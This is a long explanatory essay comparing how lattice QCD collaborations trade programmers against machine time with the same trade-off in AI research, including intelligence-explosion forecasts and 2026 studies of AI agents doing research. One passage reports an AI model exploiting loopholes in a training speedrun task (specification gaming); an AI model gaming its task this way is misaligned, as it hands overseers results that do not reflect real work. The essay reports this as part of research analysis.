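Suppose that generating an ensemble takes an amount of computing G and that each group's analysis takes A. If n groups each make their own ensemble, they spend n(G + A). If they share one, they spend G + nA. The fraction saved is

saving = (n − 1)G / [n(G + A)]

| Computing for one analysis, compared with generation | Saving when ten groups share |
|---|---|
| One tenth | 82% |
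| Half | 60% |
| Equal | 45% |
| Twice as much | 30% |

According to the 2009 MILC review, generating ensembles used to take most of the computing, but after algorithms improved, an analysis project often needed about as much as the generation had. By this formula, the computing time saved by sharing among ten groups would have fallen from around 80 percent to around 45 percent. The formula leaves out a larger benefit. Many small groups could not have made an ensemble themselves, and without the library they would have skipped the calculation or waited years.

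Sharing also saves labor, because only one team has to tune the parameters, watch the runs and check the output. But everyone inherits that team's choices. MILC had to choose the strange quark's mass before it could determine it accurately, and some of its early estimates were wrong by as much as 25 percent. Davies and colleagues found errors of 10 to 20 percent easy to correct for in the quantities they studied. MILC later made ensembles with lighter strange quarks, partly to measure how results depend on that mass.

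Bazavov and colleagues wrote in 2009 that many calculations using MILC's public ensembles had left some of them out, especially those with small lattice spacings, and that some had not used every configuration in an ensemble. This suggests that making data public does not remove the limit on analysis. It is unclear whether people or computing time were short, and MILC had finished several of the finest ensembles only within the previous year, which left little time to use them.

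### One program from theory to result

RBC/UKQCD had to generate its own ensembles for its 2020 kaon calculation, because the G-parity boundary conditions required gluon fields that nobody else had made. The people who understood the boundary conditions therefore also had to work on the simulation program, the new contractions and the analysis.

The collaboration still reused its own work. Abbott and colleagues gave the new ensemble the same parameters as an older one, apart from the boundary conditions and a lighter pion. This let them reuse the older ensemble's measured grid spacing and calculate the renormalization factors without the complications of G-parity. After the first result in 2015, they ran seven chains in parallel, each starting from a different configuration of the 2015 ensemble, and sped them up with a new algorithm for simulating a single kind of quark.

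Those chains produced enough configurations for almost 1,300 measurements, but the 2020 paper used only 741. So analysis can lag behind generation in a tightly organized group too. Machine time is a likely cause here, because the measurements needed a lot of computing and the collaboration did most of them on a different supercomputer from the ones that generated the configurations.

### What author counts miss

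Author lists are the easiest way to compare how much labor went into different results, but they can mislead.

| Result | Authors | Who made the ensembles |
|---|---|---|
| Nine comparisons with experiment (2003) | 26 | MILC, whose 11 members are among the authors |
| Kaon mixing (2009) | 3 | MILC, most of whose members are not among the authors |
| Kaon decay (2020) | 15 | The authors' own collaboration |

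Christopher Aubin, Jack Laiho and Ruth Van de Water published the kaon-mixing result. Aubin had been a MILC author in 2003, and the other two had co-written MILC's 2009 review, so they knew the ensembles well. Three people were enough because MILC had already spent years on the simulations.

The count of 15 people for the kaon decay is also too low. The paper is the third in a linked series, after one on G-parity boundary conditions and one on pion scattering. Other members of the two collaborations contributed ideas and support, and the calculations ran at seven computing centers in the United States, Britain and Japan. The author list also omits some of the people who developed the methods over the previous decades or wrote the libraries the programs use.

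Author counts can also overstate the labor, since a person who spent two weeks on a calculation counts as much as one who spent five years. Measuring research labor would require hours worked, which lattice collaborations rarely publish. Comparing author lists does show how slowly the core of a group changes. Seven of MILC's 11 authors from 2003 were also authors of the 2009 review. Tom Blum and Amarjit Soni, who turned to domain-wall quarks around 1995, were authors of the kaon result 25 years later.

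### What duplicated work is good for

If sharing saves so much, it may seem wasteful for several collaborations to make their own ensembles. But results from one set of ensembles have errors in common. If two results have the same uncertainty σ and their errors have a correlation ρ, the uncertainty of their average is

σ_average = σ × √[(1 + ρ)/2]

If two equally precise results have independent errors (correlation ρ = 0), the error on their average is about 29 percent smaller than the error on either one. The reduction is about 13 percent at ρ = 0.5 and zero at ρ = 1. Two groups that use the same configurations share their statistical fluctuations and any flaw in the sea quarks, so their errors are correlated.

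Physicists summarize the strong force's effect on kaon mixing in a number called B_K. A 2006 calculation with staggered quarks in both the kaon and the sea gave 0.83 ± 0.18, with most of the uncertainty coming from the conversion to standard units. RBC/UKQCD used domain-wall quarks in both and obtained 0.720. Its main uncertainty, about 4 percent, came from using only one grid spacing. Aubin, Laiho and Van de Water used domain-wall quarks in the kaon but kept MILC's staggered sea. Their result, converted to the same convention, is about 0.71, with an error of about 4 percent.

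The last two results agree although they use different formulations for the quark loops. This agreement was evidence for staggered loops, whose theoretical basis was still disputed in those years, that extra staggered configurations could not have provided. It does not test the domain-wall quarks inside the kaon or the RI/MOM approach to renormalization, because both calculations used them. Independent checks of this kind arrived late because domain-wall ensembles needed far more computing. Davies and colleagues had estimated in 2003 that improved staggered quarks were 50 to 1,000 times more efficient to simulate than alternatives of comparable accuracy.

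Repeating only the analysis takes less computing than repeating the whole calculation. It tests the analysts' choices but cannot reveal a fault in the ensembles. HPQCD used 22 quantities measured on MILC ensembles to determine the strength of the strong force at a standard high energy, and found 0.1183 ± 0.0008. Another group reanalyzed three of the 22, treating the perturbative series, the grid spacings and some small corrections differently, and found 0.1192 ± 0.0011. The results differ by about as much as the quoted errors, which gives some idea of how much the analysts' choices matter.

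Few groups have attempted the kaon decay into two pions, so it has had much less independent checking. By 2020 RBC/UKQCD was already developing its second method, with ordinary boundary conditions. Comparing the two methods can expose mistakes specific to the G-parity boundary conditions of the first, but they share people, programs and much of the theory, so a mistake in a shared part could go undetected.

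### How USQCD hands out machine time

American lattice physicists from all these groups can apply for time on computers that USQCD manages. Edwards puts the number of proposals at about 30 a year. USQCD had 192 members in 2025, up from about 150 in 2013. An executive committee leads it, and an advisory board that includes experimental physicists comments on its plans.

Physicists submit their main proposals for machine time once a year to a Scientific Program Committee, which had seven members in 2023, all lattice researchers. The committee posts the promising proposals on a site that only members of the collaboration can read. The whole collaboration can discuss them at an annual meeting before the committee recommends how to divide the time. Anyone who can't wait for the yearly round can write to the committee's chair and expect an answer in about a week. Physicists send a third type of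 request directly to a contact at Brookhaven, Fermilab or Jefferson Lab, the laboratories that house the machines.

In 2023 the Department of Energy's high-energy physics office was paying $2.5 million a year for computing time and $0.3 million for storage, and its nuclear physics office was paying $1 million a year for new machines, according to Edwards's report that year. The $3.5 million for computing time and machines comes to about $117,000 per proposal. Before the exascale machines opened, USQCD's own machines supplied between a third and a half of its members' computing. The rest came from national supercomputers. By 2023 USQCD no longer organized applications to the main program that allocates time on them, so research groups had to apply on their own.

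USQCD's system for allocating machine time partly addresses Neuberger's 2004 complaint that a few large collaborations got most of it. A small group can get time quickly and start on a cluster that is easy to program, which Boyle and colleagues call valuable for the "long tail" of small projects. But the members of the allocation committee are lattice physicists, and many belong to the large collaborations. In 2021 government reviewers asked for better ways to collect criticism, and USQCD then added questions about the allocation process to its user survey.

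### Jobs for the people it trains

More than 130 graduate students have finished degrees in the USQCD community since 2003, or about six a year. In his 2023 report, Edwards counted more than ten new US faculty jobs in the previous five years, or about two a year, which is roughly one for every three graduates. Others find jobs at national laboratories, abroad or in industry.

Many of the new posts depended on money from outside the universities. Edwards says the main source of jobs has been joint and "bridge" positions, in which a university shares an appointment with a laboratory or research center. The partners have included Jefferson Lab, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the RIKEN BNL Research Center, a Japanese-funded center at Brookhaven. Lattice physicists have also won more than ten of the government's early-career awards.

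In July 2025 Edwards, who had led the collaboration until 2024, ended a slide on jobs and education with the words "Very much threatened". The slide does not include the cause or the number of posts at risk. The current federal grants for lattice software end in 2027, so posts that depend on them will need new money after that.

By a rough calculation, replacing 192 members at six graduates a year would take 32 years, about the length of a career, so the field has few graduates to spare. The real balance could be better or worse, because the field can recruit from abroad and some members will probably stay only briefly. But if a large share of the graduates leave, it has to recruit from elsewhere to make up the difference.

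### The case for permanent software posts

In their 2022 white paper, Boyle and colleagues asked the Department of Energy to create careers for lattice programmers. They compared lattice software to a large particle experiment, which has permanent laboratory staff to run and maintain it. They wrote that the field "desperately requires" similar posts to keep its best experts in software and algorithms. They also quoted three computer scientists' warning that "Talent is following the money and the opportunities", which are increasingly in a few very large companies and start-ups.

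They also asked the department to pay for five-year tenure-track appointments shared between laboratories and universities. They wrote that most of the field's leading people worked at laboratories, and that the field needed a similar group at the best universities, where professors recruit doctoral students. They added that theoretical particle physics had been slow to recognize the importance of computing. This presumably makes it harder for a physicist who mainly writes software to become a professor.

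These authors would benefit from what they propose. Nine of the 18 worked at American national laboratories, where the permanent posts would be, and several others ran university groups that could gain joint appointments. Boyle, Pedro and Qiang (2022), in *CompF2*, made similar requests for six areas of computing in particle physics, including cosmology and detector simulation. The concern therefore extended beyond lattice QCD, but Peter Boyle was the first author of both documents, so they are not independent.

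The white paper also doesn't say how many programmers left or how much work their departure delayed. The field does not always lose the people who leave, as the QUDA developers at Nvidia show. Permanent posts also commit money for decades, and a laboratory may be left with experts in a kind of computer that is no longer sold.

The request looks reasonable next to the price of machine time, though. Three software posts at the 2013 rate of about $175,000 each would cost $525,000 a year, or 15 percent of what the government was spending on USQCD's computing in 2023. If that money came out of the computing budget, programs would have to run 18 percent faster for the remaining 85 percent to do as much work as before (1/0.85 ≈ 1.18). In rare cases, new solvers have produced tenfold gains. Three more programmers might not find a gain that large, but they would need only a small part of it. Faster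 programs would also save time on the national supercomputers, which this calculation leaves out.

### Why experts are slow to replace

Anyone can read the files from a port or a new measurement code, but they seldom record why the programmer rejected other designs or which plausible results turned out to be wrong. The random-number mistake in RBC/UKQCD's 2015 calculation, for instance, was not visible in the final numbers. People who have dealt with such problems know where to look for the next one.

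Newcomers mostly learn a program by working beside someone who already knows it, so when its only expert leaves, the group also loses its teacher. According to Boyle, Pedro and Qiang, physics students usually have to learn advanced computing outside their ordinary training, which is a burden, especially for those who do not already know an expert. This probably also reduces the number of people who could take over from an expert who leaves.

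Short contracts make the problem worse. Suppose a new programmer needs 18 months before doing useful work on a large lattice library. That leaves half of a three-year contract for useful work, but 85 percent of a ten-year post. At the 2013 rate, a useful year then costs $350,000 on the short contract and about $206,000 in the long post. The 18 months is an assumption, and most newcomers contribute something sooner, but a useful year costs less in the long post whenever training takes a substantial part of a short contract.

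A group can protect itself by having two people who know each essential program. If each has a one in ten chance of leaving in a given year, independently of the other, the chance of losing both that year is one in a hundred, compared with one in ten for a group with a single expert. The second expert costs an extra salary every year, though, and a funding agency may see that as waste in years when nobody leaves. MILC had no second expert when one developer's move to Google delayed its GPU project.

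Physicists can write down part of what they know, as lattice experts did for the AI agent of Gao and colleagues, but they have to do it before they leave the field. A doctorate typically takes five or six years, so a student who starts in 2026 could take over from one of these experts in about 2032, but only if a job is available.

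## How labor and computing power trade off in AI research

Lattice collaborations have to weigh another programmer against more machine time, and AI companies face the same choice with far more money. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, more than a thousand times what the US government paid for USQCD's computing in 2023. A large supply of automated researchers could speed up AI research enormously if labor can replace computing power, but they would mostly wait for experiments to finish if it can't.

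### What AI companies use computing power for

During a training run, a program adjusts billions of numbers in an AI model until the model predicts its training data well. The final run, which produces the released model, takes a fairly small part of the research budget. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put it at 9.6 percent of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024. The figures were 22.6 percent for MiniMax and 12.3 percent for Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they sold shares in Hong Kong. The rest went to experiments, artificial training data, and models that the companies never released. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so their share of the calculations is smaller than their share of the spending.

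The labor in AI research includes coming up with ideas, choosing which to test, writing and debugging code, deciding how large an experiment has to be, and interpreting the results. In a typical experiment, researchers train one small model with a new method and another without it, then compare the two.

AI agents run on the same kind of chips as the experiments, so computing power can supply labor too. Below, K is the computing power used for experiments, and L is research labor, whether people or AI agents do it.

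### A production function for research

Economists often describe such a trade-off with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution:

Y = [aKʳ + (1 − a)Lʳ]^(1/r), with elasticity σ = 1/(1 − r)

Y is the pace of research and a is the weight on computing power. The elasticity σ is the percentage by which a cost-minimizing company raises its ratio of computing power (K) to labor (L) when wages rise by 1 percent relative to the price of computing. Economists call the two inputs complements if σ is below 1 and substitutes if σ is above 1. At σ = 1 the formula becomes Y = KᵃL¹⁻ᵃ, the Cobb-Douglas function.

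Suppose that a = 0.5, computing power stays at 1 and labor rises from 1 to 1,000:

- σ = 0.5 (r = −1): Y = 1/(0.5 + 0.5/1,000) ≈ 2
- σ = 1 (r = 0): Y = √1,000 ≈ 32
- σ = 2 (r = 0.5): Y = (0.5 + 0.5 × √1,000)² ≈ 266

The table adds other values. Each entry is the pace of research compared with the starting point.

| Elasticity σ | r | Labor × 2 | Labor × 10 | Labor × 1,000 | Unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
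| 0.5 | −1 | 1.33 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | 1.38 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 1.40 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.41 | 3.2 | 32 | no ceiling |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.46 | 4.3 | 266 | no ceiling |

If the elasticity is below 1, no amount of labor can raise the result above a^(1/r). But doubling labor gives nearly the same result in every row, so we can learn very little about the elasticity from ordinary changes in staffing. The rows differ much only when labor grows tenfold or more, as it might if AI agents did the research.

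The formula is symmetric, so it also covers cases where computing power replaces labor. For example, HPQCD's heavy-HISQ method used finer grids instead of a matching calculation.

### Estimates from four AI companies

The first estimate of this elasticity for leading AI companies comes from Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*. They gathered data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, 27 company-years in all. If the companies minimize their costs, the production function implies

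ln(K/L) = σ ln(w/p) + constant

where w is the wage and p the price of a unit of computing. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages over the decade, and companies gave each employee much more of it. The slope of the relation is the elasticity, and it came out at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34 or 0.66 depending on how they calculated it. By this estimate labor and computing power are strong substitutes.

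Models have grown so much that an experiment close to the size of the largest model takes far more computing than it used to. So Whitfill and Wu next replaced K, their computing input, with the number of such "frontier" experiments a company could run, which is K divided by the computing used for training. The elasticity fell to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18 or 0.42. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is consistent with zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing unless the number of large experiments grows too.

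The data are too weak to decide between the two. Companies do not publish how much computing their research uses, so Whitfill and Wu took a press report that OpenAI's research computing was a third of its training computing in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. If the true ratio were constant, an error in its value would change only the constant in the equation, but a constant ratio also means that the number of frontier experiments never changed, and this number is the input whose effect they wanted to measure. The series for training computing then appears on both sides of the equation, which helps to explain why the frontier version fits so closely. Denain and Wu's figures imply that OpenAI's research computing that year was about nine times its training computing, not a third of it, although the sources may define research computing differently.

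The frontier estimate stayed between −0.77 and 0.13 when Whitfill and Wu changed the years, the companies or the method. The raw-computing estimate was usually well above 1, but it dropped to 0.89 when they calculated the price of computing in another way. They describe this result as qualitatively similar, although a value below 1 implies that labor and computing are complements. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, reviewed the evidence in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (September 2026) and called the findings inconclusive.

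### Why the number matters

The elasticity is central to forecasts of a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve AI algorithms faster and faster without any new hardware. Whitfill and Wu write the improvement of algorithms as

dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

Here A is the quality of the algorithms, F is the production function above, and θ is a constant. The exponent φ describes whether past progress makes the next improvement easier or harder to find, and λ accounts for researchers getting in each other's way. If AI systems can do everything human researchers do, better algorithms let a company run more of those systems on the same chips, so L grows with A.

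| Elasticity | Condition for explosive growth |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | φ + λ > 1 |
| Exactly 1 | φ + (1 − a)λ > 1 |
| Below 1 | φ > 1 |

The last condition is very hard to meet. If φ were above 1, a constant number of human researchers could have set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. So an elasticity a little below 1 would rule out an endless explosion but not a large burst of progress first, since at σ = 0.83 the ceiling is 32 times the original pace.

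### The case that computing power need not block progress

Researchers at Forethought, which studies how the world might handle very advanced AI, have argued that an intelligence explosion is plausible. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) wrote that feedback loops could overcome diminishing returns once AI automates AI research. Researchers at Epoch AI, which collects data on trends in AI, objected that experiments would become the bottleneck. They had no estimate for AI research, so they used the elasticity of about 0.7 between labor and capital that economists had found in American manufacturing. By the formula, unlimited labor would make progress only about six times faster at that elasticity.

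Tom Davidson answered this in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). One of his arguments is that economists usually estimate the manufacturing figure in settings where the ratio of labor to capital varies by about a factor of two, so applying it to increases of a thousandfold or more is, in his words, "truly heroic". The table supports this, since at a factor of two the formula gives almost the same output for any elasticity. Long-run estimates also tend to be higher than short-run ones, perhaps because firms eventually reorganize around whichever input is plentiful. Fast-thinking AI researchers might reorganize within weeks.

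Another argument is that economists count workers without measuring how good they are. Davidson cites a survey that asked eight AI researchers what would happen if everyone at an AI company became as good as its best employee. Their median answer was that progress would be six times faster. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but they suggest that better researchers could get much more out of the same computers, as Berkowitz's group did for the neutron's axial coupling.

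Davidson also thinks the ceilings implied by economists' estimates are implausibly low. AI researchers can list many ways to use extra thought, such as stopping unpromising experiments early, running smaller ones, or optimizing every layer of the software. Davidson thinks the ceiling is probably at least ten times the present pace, which would put r above −0.3. This is a judgment about what AI researchers could achieve, so it is unlikely to persuade someone who expects those gains to run out quickly.

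r probably lies between −0.2 and 0, which means an elasticity between 0.83 and 1. Davidson says the choice within this range makes little difference until labor has grown by about five orders of magnitude. The table suggests that it matters sooner, because with a thousandfold increase in labor the pace is already 10 at one end of the range and 32 at the other. Davidson gave a 10 to 40 percent chance that algorithms alone could increase effective training computing 100,000-fold within a year. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden gave about a 60 percent chance of fitting more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20 percent chance of fitting in more than ten.

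### How large an experiment has to be

Much of the dispute is about how large researchers' experiments need to be. If an algorithm becomes twice as efficient, a company can train a model of a given ability with half the computing, and so run twice as many experiments. Davidson argues that both inputs would then grow during an explosion even with a fixed stock of chips. The skeptics reply that researchers learn most from experiments close in size to the largest models, and that better algorithms don't increase the number of those because the company uses the saved computing to make its largest model more capable.

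Davidson objects that the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of computing, so the number of near-frontier experiments must have fallen over the past decade, yet algorithms kept improving. In a LessWrong discussion of *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, one commenter pointed out that the number may not have fallen within a single company. A company that spends $100 million on a model instead of $1 million can still run 500 experiments, each a thousandth of the size of the main run, for another $50 million.

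Another commenter used historical growth rates to argue against the complements view. Computing for AI experiments had grown by about eight orders of magnitude in 13 years, and research labor by three or four. If the two were strong complements, labor would have become a hard limit long ago, and companies would be spending a shrinking share of their budgets on chips as chips got cheaper. Davidson accepted this as a strong objection to formulas that use raw computing. The objection is weaker if the true input is near-frontier experiments, whose number has changed much less.

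The same commenter imagined a company with OpenAI's computers whose staff think ten times more slowly. If its progress would also be about ten times slower, it would be odd for faster thinking to stop helping at exactly the speed of human researchers. A skeptic can answer that the slow company would have more computing power than it could use, whereas real researchers ask for more. Davidson thought even the slow company could probably use the extra computing power, since it could search automatically through many designs.

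Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a piece for Epoch AI, show how much depends on this question. They divide the growth of algorithmic efficiency by the growth of research effort, using OpenAI's staff and computing budget. The growth rates are in natural logarithms, so 1.1 a year means roughly a tripling:

1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

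The 1.3 and 0.85 are the growth rates of computing and staff, and the 0.67 is computing's share of research spending. A self-sustaining acceleration requires a value above 1. If only labor grows and the elasticity is 1, the 0.96 must be multiplied by labor's share of about a third, which gives 0.32. But if better algorithms also multiply the number of useful experiments, as Davidson argues, the full 0.96 applies, which is too close to 1 to settle whether the acceleration would sustain itself. Ho and Whitfill's other estimates, based on counts of published papers, were mostly above 1 before the correction, and they warn that both sets of data leave out ideas borrowed from elsewhere.

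Researchers could settle the matter by finding out whether improvements discovered on small models also work on large ones, which Josephson, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, identifies as a crux of the debate. Some evidence favors the skeptics. According to a study that Cunningham and colleagues cite, algorithms for the main stage of training improved about 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) suggests that a handful of changes that help mainly at large scale may account for much of the measured gain. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example:

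C = min(A, T) × T

C is the model's ability, A is the quality of its algorithms, and T is the computing used to train it. Once A exceeds T, better algorithms do not raise C until the company has more computing. Lattice physicists have met a milder version of this problem, since the topological charge slows down only on very fine grids.

### Evidence from 2026

Cunningham and colleagues ask how much each improvement in AI models raises the productivity of AI research as a whole, and how large that effect must be for the process to sustain itself. This approach avoids estimating the elasticity. They measure the models' ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests, and calculate that each extra point would have to raise research productivity by about 15 percent.

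To estimate how far away this is, they used a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported working about four times faster with Claude models. The index had risen by 16 points since early 2025, so each point corresponded to a speedup of about 9 percent (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would put the true value further below the threshold, although they expect it to be rising. Technical workers surveyed by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times.

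As a second check, their model implies that the gain per point equals the share of research spending that goes to running AI models, multiplied by a factor between about 0.15 and 0.3. To reach 15 percent, companies would have to spend between half and nearly all of their research budgets on running AI models. Nobody outside the companies knows the actual share, but Cunningham and colleagues think it is still small compared with salaries and experiments. It is growing fast, though. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, so it must have started at 1 percent or less. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents had recently been doubling roughly every month.

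We could eventually use these spending figures to estimate the elasticity. As AI makes labor cheaper, companies will spend a smaller share of their budgets on it if labor and computing power are complements, and a larger share if they are substitutes. We would need the total spent on people and agents together, because a company that replaces staff with agents may only be moving money within its labor budget.

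Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies randomly vary how much labor and computing each team gets, and Ho and Whitfill also want randomized computing budgets. An easier option is to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or twice as much of both. But under the production function, doubling the researchers would speed up a team by 33 to 46 percent for any elasticity from 0.5 to 2, and no manager can guess precisely enough to tell those elasticities apart. Asking about a tenfold increase would be more useful, though managers have less experience to base an answer on. Some new models leave the problem out. For example, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) sets aside bottlenecks in experimental computing to study when AI labor can replace human labor.

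### How fast computing power is growing

The formulas above hold computing power fixed, but companies keep adding chips. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. There are signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

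If labor and computing power are complements, this growth raises the limit on research progress every year. If labor is already plentiful and the elasticity of substitution is well below 1, the pace of research follows the computing available for experiments. Individual companies can expand their computing faster than the total grows for a while by taking a larger share of it. Anthropic's spending on computing is rising about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold, although these figures include the cost of serving customers. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* suggests that the leading companies still have room to increase their share. It also notes that the industry is already investing nearly $1 trillion a year, so a faster build-out would require dramatic economic changes.

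The supply of potential AI labor is growing faster still. Over the past year, the capacity of the world's chips to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold, while their overall computing power grew 2.6-fold. Companies will therefore have more and more agents for each experiment they can run, so the value of the elasticity will matter more.

### Why lattice QCD cannot supply the number

Whitfill and Wu's method for estimating this elasticity doesn't fit lattice QCD well, even though the field has a longer record than AI research and its physicists publish detailed error budgets. The method assumes that a company buys both labor and computing power at market prices and can exchange one for the other. A lattice group gets much of its machine time from a committee and can't spend it on salaries. If funders keep the split of money between people and machines roughly constant, the method will return an elasticity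 of 1 whatever the physicists could have achieved with a different mix. The US government's yearly spending on USQCD's computing changed little between 2013 and 2023, while the price of a calculation fell greatly. This steady spending probably reflects funders' choices more than the physics.

Measuring the output is also difficult. Since the statistical error from N independent samples falls as 1/√N, we could measure output as one divided by the square of the error. By that measure, the estimate of the B⁺ meson's decay constant improved about 37-fold between 2011 and 2017. But the 2020 result for ε′/ε would be a step backward, because its total error is larger than that of the less reliable 2015 result.

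A proper estimate would need three kinds of data for each result.

| Data | What collaborations publish | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Machine hours | Some totals, such as 1.5 exaflop-hours for the 2020 kaon decay | Failed runs, tests, and a fair share of ensembles that several groups use |
| Person-years | Author lists | Hours by type of work, including theorists and library programmers who are not authors |
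| Error sizes | Detailed error budgets | Errors recalculated after later work exposes a mistake |

Even with complete records, the trade-off would be hard to estimate, because promising projects attract both more people and more machine time. An economist would need cases where one input changed for reasons unrelated to the physics. USQCD's yearly allocations might provide some, since a proposal that just missed its full request probably differs little from one that just got it. But with about 30 proposals a year, collecting enough of these near misses could take decades. A late supercomputer or an unexpected resignation, such as the one that delayed MILC's GPU work, would also be useful, but only if someone had recorded how many hours the rest of the group was working at the time.

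## Whether automated researchers would meet the same limits

The history of lattice QCD shows jobs for which the field was short of people at some point, though it cannot be used to estimate the elasticity. Each job has a counterpart in AI research, and during 2026 several groups measured how well AI agents do this work.

| Job | Example in lattice QCD | Counterpart in AI research | Ways to check the work |
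|---|---|---|---|
| Porting | Moving QUDA to AMD chips | Making training programs run fast on new chips | Compare speed and output with the old program |
| Checkable calculation | Matching factors | Raising a model's score on fixed tests | Test questions the agent can't see |
| New methods | Two pions in a box | A new way of training models | Repeat the training, also on larger models |
| Analysis judgment | Choosing a fit | Choosing experiments and reading noisy results | Other researchers' opinions |
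| Training and coordination | Replacing a programmer who leaves | Dividing work among many agents | Teams that work separately |

### Programming

Agents have eased the shortage of programmers more than any other shortage. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (May 2026) that the vast majority of people Clark meets at leading AI companies and around Silicon Valley now code entirely through AI systems. Anthropic sells such systems, and Clark's acquaintances are not a random sample, but other evidence also suggests that agents are good at this work. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a contest to train an image-recognition network to 94 percent accuracy on one GPU as quickly as possible. Claude Fable 5 set the best time, partly by using the GPU more efficiently, which is also the aim of porting lattice QCD code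 to new hardware. It was also the best at exploiting loopholes in the task.

OpenAI went further and had its GPT-5.6 Sol model post-train a smaller model, Luna, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*. Post-training follows the main training run and shapes how a model behaves. OpenAI said using Sol for this saved its researchers several weeks. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that the company's 81-page technical report on the models does not mention Sol's post-training of Luna.

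Porting suits agents because they can check the new program almost exactly against the old one. If agents that could port code had existed in 2012, MILC's GPU project would probably have lost less time when its developer left for Google. They would have helped less with the part of the exascale work that was delayed until AMD and Intel finished their own software, unless those companies had used agents too.

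### Tasks that come with a score

Lundstrum's agents could do matching calculations partly because theory provides many exact checks. The closest equivalent in AI research is a task with an automatic score. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents reduce ten known faults in small language models, such as deception, made-up claims, and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief).

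For each fault, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read the earlier results, wrote a short paper describing a training method, and trained the small model with it for about 30 minutes on one GPU. A separate program then scored the trained model on three to five public tests:

cᵢ = (sᵢ − bᵢ) / (1 − bᵢ), total = (c₁ × c₂ × … × cₖ)^(1/k)

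Here bᵢ is the untrained model's score on test i, sᵢ is the trained model's score, and cᵢ is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved. The total is the product of the shares, so a method with shares of 0.9, 0.9 and 0 on three tests gets zero, and an agent could not win by improving on only some of the tests.

For all ten faults, the leading method also improved the model's score on a test the agents never saw, and the gains held on models up to 4.7 times larger. When the agents optimized for a single test, the gains did not carry over to other tests.

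Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked on AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. Each person had up to eight hours and could not revise an idea after seeing how it scored. The ideas covered seven of the ten faults. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. In another 30 runs, agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction.

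Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the agents could learn from their failures and the people could not. The agents' best result also came from roughly 150 scored methods, which would take about 75 GPU-hours to train, while each human idea got three training runs, or about 1.5 GPU-hours. If all 150 methods had been equally good, noise alone would still have put the highest score about 2.6 standard deviations above the average. The unseen test shows that the gains were more than noise, but the measured margin over the human ideas is probably too large.

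The agents therefore replaced some human thought with trial and error, which was possible because each trial took only half an hour. Physicists improved their simulation algorithms in a similar way on small grids, but they could not have tried 150 versions of the kaon calculation because a single one took so much machine time.

Chen and colleagues paid people $150 an hour, while an agent cost about $4 an hour to run. A full search by five agents for 48 hours would cost about $960, less than eight hours of one researcher's time.

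### Checking without exact tests

A matching calculation that breaks one of the theory's exact rules must be wrong. Lattice physicists also know some answers in advance, such as what a correlator must look like when the strong force is switched off. AI researchers can test exactly whether code runs faster or gives the same output, but they have no exact test for whether a new training method will work on next year's model.

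*RL is bottlenecked by evaluation, not algorithms* (Vinitsky, 2026) describes this problem in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Researchers still rely heavily on variants of an algorithm from around 2016. Vinitsky argues that better algorithms probably exist, but that researchers have no agreed way to rank them. A paper reports scores on standard tests, but its readers care about a different problem, on which nobody has tried the method yet.

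Weak checks do more harm when ideas are plentiful. Suppose that a fraction p of new ideas work, that every working idea passes a check, and that a fraction f of the others pass by mistake. Then the share of accepted ideas that really work is

p / [p + (1 − p) f]

If 5 percent of ideas work and 10 percent of the failures are accepted by mistake, only 34 percent of the accepted ideas are good. The share rises to 84 percent if 1 percent of the failures are accepted, and to 98 percent if 0.1 percent are. Ten times as many ideas would leave these shares the same but produce ten times as many false results, which later work may build on.

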